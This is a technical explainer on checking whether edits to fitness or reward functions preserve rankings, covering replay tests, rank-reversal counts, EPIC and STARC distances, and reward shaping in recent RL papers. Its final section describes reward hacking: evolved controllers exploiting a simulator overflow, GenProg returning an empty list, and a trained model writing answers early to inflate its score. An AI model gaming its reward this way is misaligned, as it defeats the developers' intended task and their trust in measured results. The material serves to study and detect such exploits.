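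The conditions for invariance apply to the whole program, so it helps to list every place where the program uses a score. Stopping rules, penalties and rounding can all alter the outcome even when the fitness change doesn't affect the selection rule.

### Replaying a run

A replay test runs the search twice with the same random numbers, once with each fitness function, and compares the populations after every generation. If the theorem implies that the runs are identical, the populations must match exactly. The first generation in which they differ shows where to look for the mistake.

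Two controls make the result easier to trust. Two runs with the original function should give identical populations. If they don't, something else varies between runs, such as the order in which parallel evaluations finish. A run with the negative of the original function should give a different population. If it doesn't, the test may be comparing the wrong data.

The test covers only the candidates that the runs visit, so it can miss an edit that matters later. Suppose a programmer replaces f with min(f, 1,000), which turns all scores above 1,000 into ties. If the best score in a run of 50 generations is 870, the original and edited runs match throughout and the edit looks harmless. A longer run could reach scores above 1,000, where the cap takes effect.

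False alarms are also possible. If the new fitness function draws extra random numbers from the generator that also drives mutation, every later mutation changes, even if the ranking stays the same. Giving the evaluation its own generator prevents this. Language models cause a similar problem. A model on a company's server may answer the same prompt differently the next time, so the tester has to store the answers and reuse them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) released the reward programs that their language models wrote for *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, so others can repeat the training without calling the models again.

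### Counting rank reversals

The other test scores a sample of candidates under both functions, without running a search, and counts the pairs whose order changes, including ties that appear or disappear. If fitness is noisy, both functions should receive the same noise.

If 1% of all pairs are reversed, a sample of 300 independent pairs will contain no reversals only about 5% of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the true share is below 1%. Forming 300 independent pairs takes 600 candidates. Although 25 candidates also form 300 pairs, each candidate appears in 24 of them, so those pairs are far from independent.

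Even if reversals are rare, a single one can be disastrous, because evolution doesn't sample candidates at random. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the new function. A random sample of 1,000 would contain no such candidate about 90% of the time, but once evolution finds one, its descendants can fill the population. The sample should therefore include candidates from late generations of runs under both functions.

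Reversals among inferior candidates can matter too. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can reach states A, B and C. Its user prefers them in that order, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks them A, C, B. It goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

For a method that uses the sizes of scores, such as proportional selection, a count of zero isn't enough.

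### Distances that ignore shaping and scale

Comparing reward functions by the policies they favour is expensive, because someone has to run or train those policies. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the rewards directly, with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes any potential-based shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

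S and S′ are independent draws from a chosen distribution of states, and A is a draw from a chosen distribution of actions. Shaping with a higher Φ(s) lowers both R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the two changes cancel because the second term is subtracted. The other terms remove Φ(s′) and any constant in the same way.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards and converts it into a distance:

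D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Shaping and positive scaling leave it unchanged.

The correlation depends on a third choice, the *coverage distribution*, which determines how often each move appears in the comparison. Suppose a task has one state and three actions: working, which earns 1, idling, which earns 0, and cheating, which earns −1. An edit raises the reward for cheating to 2, making it the best action. In this task the first step only subtracts the average reward, so the distance depends on how often the data include cheating. The table assumes that working and idling each make up half of the remaining data.

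| Share of cheating in the data | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| One third | 0.87 |
| 1% | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 |

The edit is equally harmful in all three rows. Gleave and colleagues prove that someone who optimises R₂ instead of R₁ loses at most

16K · ‖R₁‖ · D/(1 − γ)

in expected return, where ‖R₁‖ measures the size of the original rewards. K must be large enough that neither optimal policy ever makes any move more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. In the last row K is 1,000, since the new optimal policy always cheats. The bound is then more than 500 times the actual loss, so a distance of 0.09 offers no reassurance.

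EPIC's first step also uses moves between randomly chosen states, many of which can't occur. Gleave and colleagues include them because they may be possible in another environment. A formula written by hand gives these moves a definite value, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a reward model learned from data may not give them sensible ones.

Skalse and colleagues instead tie the comparison to one environment. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances, and one way to remove shaping in it is

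c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Here S′ is drawn from the environment's own transitions, and V(s) is the expected return from s under R for any one fixed policy. The result is then divided by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares over all moves. A common version of the distance is half the gap between the two normalised rewards:

d = ½ · ‖c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖‖.

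This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. EPIC can give a positive distance in such cases because it isn't invariant to redistribution over next states. In the cheating example, d is 0.87 if the fixed policy chooses all three actions equally often and 0.81 if it always works. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, since two vectors of length one at right angles are √2 apart. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives 0.5 for this case, which doesn't match the formula.

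Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss for any pair of policies, not just the optimal ones. Computing the distance requires knowing or estimating the transitions. In a large environment, the program must work from samples, which can also miss rare transitions.

### Which systems of 2026 have the shaping guarantee

Several recent training methods use potentials or cite the shaping theorem. They all use reinforcement learning rather than evolution, but the same procedure applies because the theorem concerns the rewards.

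*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* has the strongest claim. A vision-language model looks at pairs of images from a robot task and picks the one closer to the goal. A second model learns a score from these choices. The potential is 0.9 times that score, squeezed between 0 and 1, or zero in a terminal state. This potential has the required form, so the earlier theorems provide the guarantee. Whenever the potential changes, the program recalculates the shaping for all stored moves so that they all use the same version.

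Episodes end only when time runs out, after 500 or 280 steps, so the potential must be zero at that moment. The definition of the potential includes this exception but the published pseudocode does not, so the code needs to be checked. With γ = 0.99, failing to set the potential to zero would add at most 0.006 to the return for 500-step episodes or 0.054 for 280-step episodes, while the task gives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal.

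The evidence for faster learning is experimental. The model's choices were right 48% to 75% of the time across tasks, and the gains were small on tasks where it did no better than chance. In a further test with labels that were all deliberately wrong, the agents still learned the task. An alternative method that added the learned score directly to the reward converged to worse policies in some tasks.

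Hounwanou and colleagues claim that the invariance guarantee holds for potentials that a language model assigns to a state s and a current subgoal g. Their shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), which uses the old subgoal in both terms. When the subgoal changes from g to g′, the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′) instead of Φ(s′, g), so the sum of the shaping rewards no longer telescopes.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The direct route takes one step and returns 1. A detour first picks up a useless key, which is the first subgoal the language model generated. The potential is 1 when the agent holds the key under that subgoal and 0 otherwise. The detour returns 1.8, with 0.9 from shaping for the key and 0.9 from the goal, so shaping changes the optimal policy. Using γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g) as the shaping term would reduce the detour's return to 0.9 and make the direct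 route optimal again.

Neither of the paper's experiments could have revealed this. The three-state check had no subgoals. The grid-world pilot study ran with shaping switched off, and its agents never completed a subgoal.

Wang and colleagues state that their rewards carry no invariance guarantee. Their language models write reward programs freely, with bonuses for events such as picking up a key, and the support for these rewards is measured success. On a task with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time after the model had revised its reward program using the results of short trial runs. On a task with lava, rewards written in one attempt lowered average success from 64.4% to 38.2%, though with large differences between runs. When Wang and colleagues gave the one-attempt version the same instructions as the revised one, none of six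 comparisons between them stayed significant after correction for multiple testing.

The last two methods combine potential differences with *group normalisation*, in which the program generates several attempts at the same task and standardises their scores within the group.

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that can crop or zoom an image before it answers a question. The model is prompted for an answer before and after it uses this tool, and each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The difference between the two scores, Δ, is an extra training signal. In an appendix, *TACO* proves the classical shaping theorem and interprets Δ as a difference of potentials, but calls this "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee".

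The caution is justified, because Δ is only one term of the telescoping sum. The reward has no term for the potential before the tool call and none that subtracts the potential at the end. A model that answers correctly from the start gets Δ = 0 and one that is wrong first and right afterwards gets Δ = 2, even though both end with the same answer. After normalisation, the value depends on the other attempts too. In a group of eight, an attempt with Δ = 0 gets about −0.4 if one of the others has Δ = 2 and about −1 if four do. The program also switches the signal off when Δ is negative. Feng and colleagues give the signal a weight of 0.15, against 1 for the final answer, which limits its influence but doesn't make it cancel.

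Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) state in *PGPO* that they do not claim the guarantee. They train agents on text-based household and shopping tasks, and define the potential of a state, Φ(s), as the average return of all attempts that passed through it. For each action, the program calculates γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and normalises it among all visits to the same state s. These visits share the same Φ(s), so subtracting their mean removes it. The result compares only where the actions lead, and no later term cancels it. Two actions that lead to states with potentials of 0.9 and 0.1 get 1 and −1, and so do two actions that lead to states with potentials of 0.51 and 0.49.

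This can still be a good training signal. It increased success on familiar household tasks from 89.7% to 93.0% when it was added to an existing signal with a weight that shrank as the success rate rose. At full weight, it lowered success to 87.6%.

### Selection when a language model writes the programs

Program-evolution systems need the same scrutiny, starting with how they choose parents. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe two rules in ShinkaEvolve that use fitness. One selects the program ranked r with probability proportional to 1/r^α, where α sets the selection pressure. Strictly increasing transformations of fitness don't change these probabilities because they preserve the ranking.

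The other rule weights a program with score F by

1/(1 + exp(−λ(F − median))) · 1/(1 + number of offspring so far).

Adding a constant to every score moves the median by the same amount, so the probabilities under this rule don't change. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. With λ = 1, no offspring yet and scores of 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. Doubling the scores changes them to 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59.

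Ranking the parents doesn't make the whole search invariant if the prompt contains their scores. A language model may respond differently to a score of 0.98 than to one of 98, and theorems about selection don't cover that. The advice in the prompt can also depend on the scale. Wang and colleagues' program warns that a reward may be too weak if the mean shaped reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, and that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task if the mean reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. With a mean reward of 0.06 and a success rate of 5%, the language model gets the first warning. Multiplying all rewards by ten produces the second warning instead, although the ranking of policies is the same.

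### Faithful to the wrong optimum

An edit can pass every test of invariance and still leave a bad fitness function as bad as before. Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection includes two older examples of bad fitness functions. In the 1990s, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake landing aircraft gently. Some applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as almost zero. They received nearly perfect scores for landings that would have destroyed the aircraft. Later, a system called GenProg evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program. The fitness test checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list.

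Models trained by reinforcement learning still learn such shortcuts. In 2026, Feng and colleagues tried a version of TACO that rewarded the sum of the scores before and after the tool call instead of their difference. The model learned to write its answer early, which raised both scores. Its accuracy during training rose fastest at first, but levelled off and ended below that of a model trained on the final answer alone.

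Cubing Feldt's scores, taking their logarithm or ranking them would have kept the destructive landing on top. Potential-based shaping likewise keeps an optimal policy optimal, even if that policy exploits a faulty reward. An edit has to change the ranking to remove an exploit, so a repair should fail the rank-reversal test. If the exploiting candidate still outranks the legitimate ones in the sample, the repair hasn't worked.
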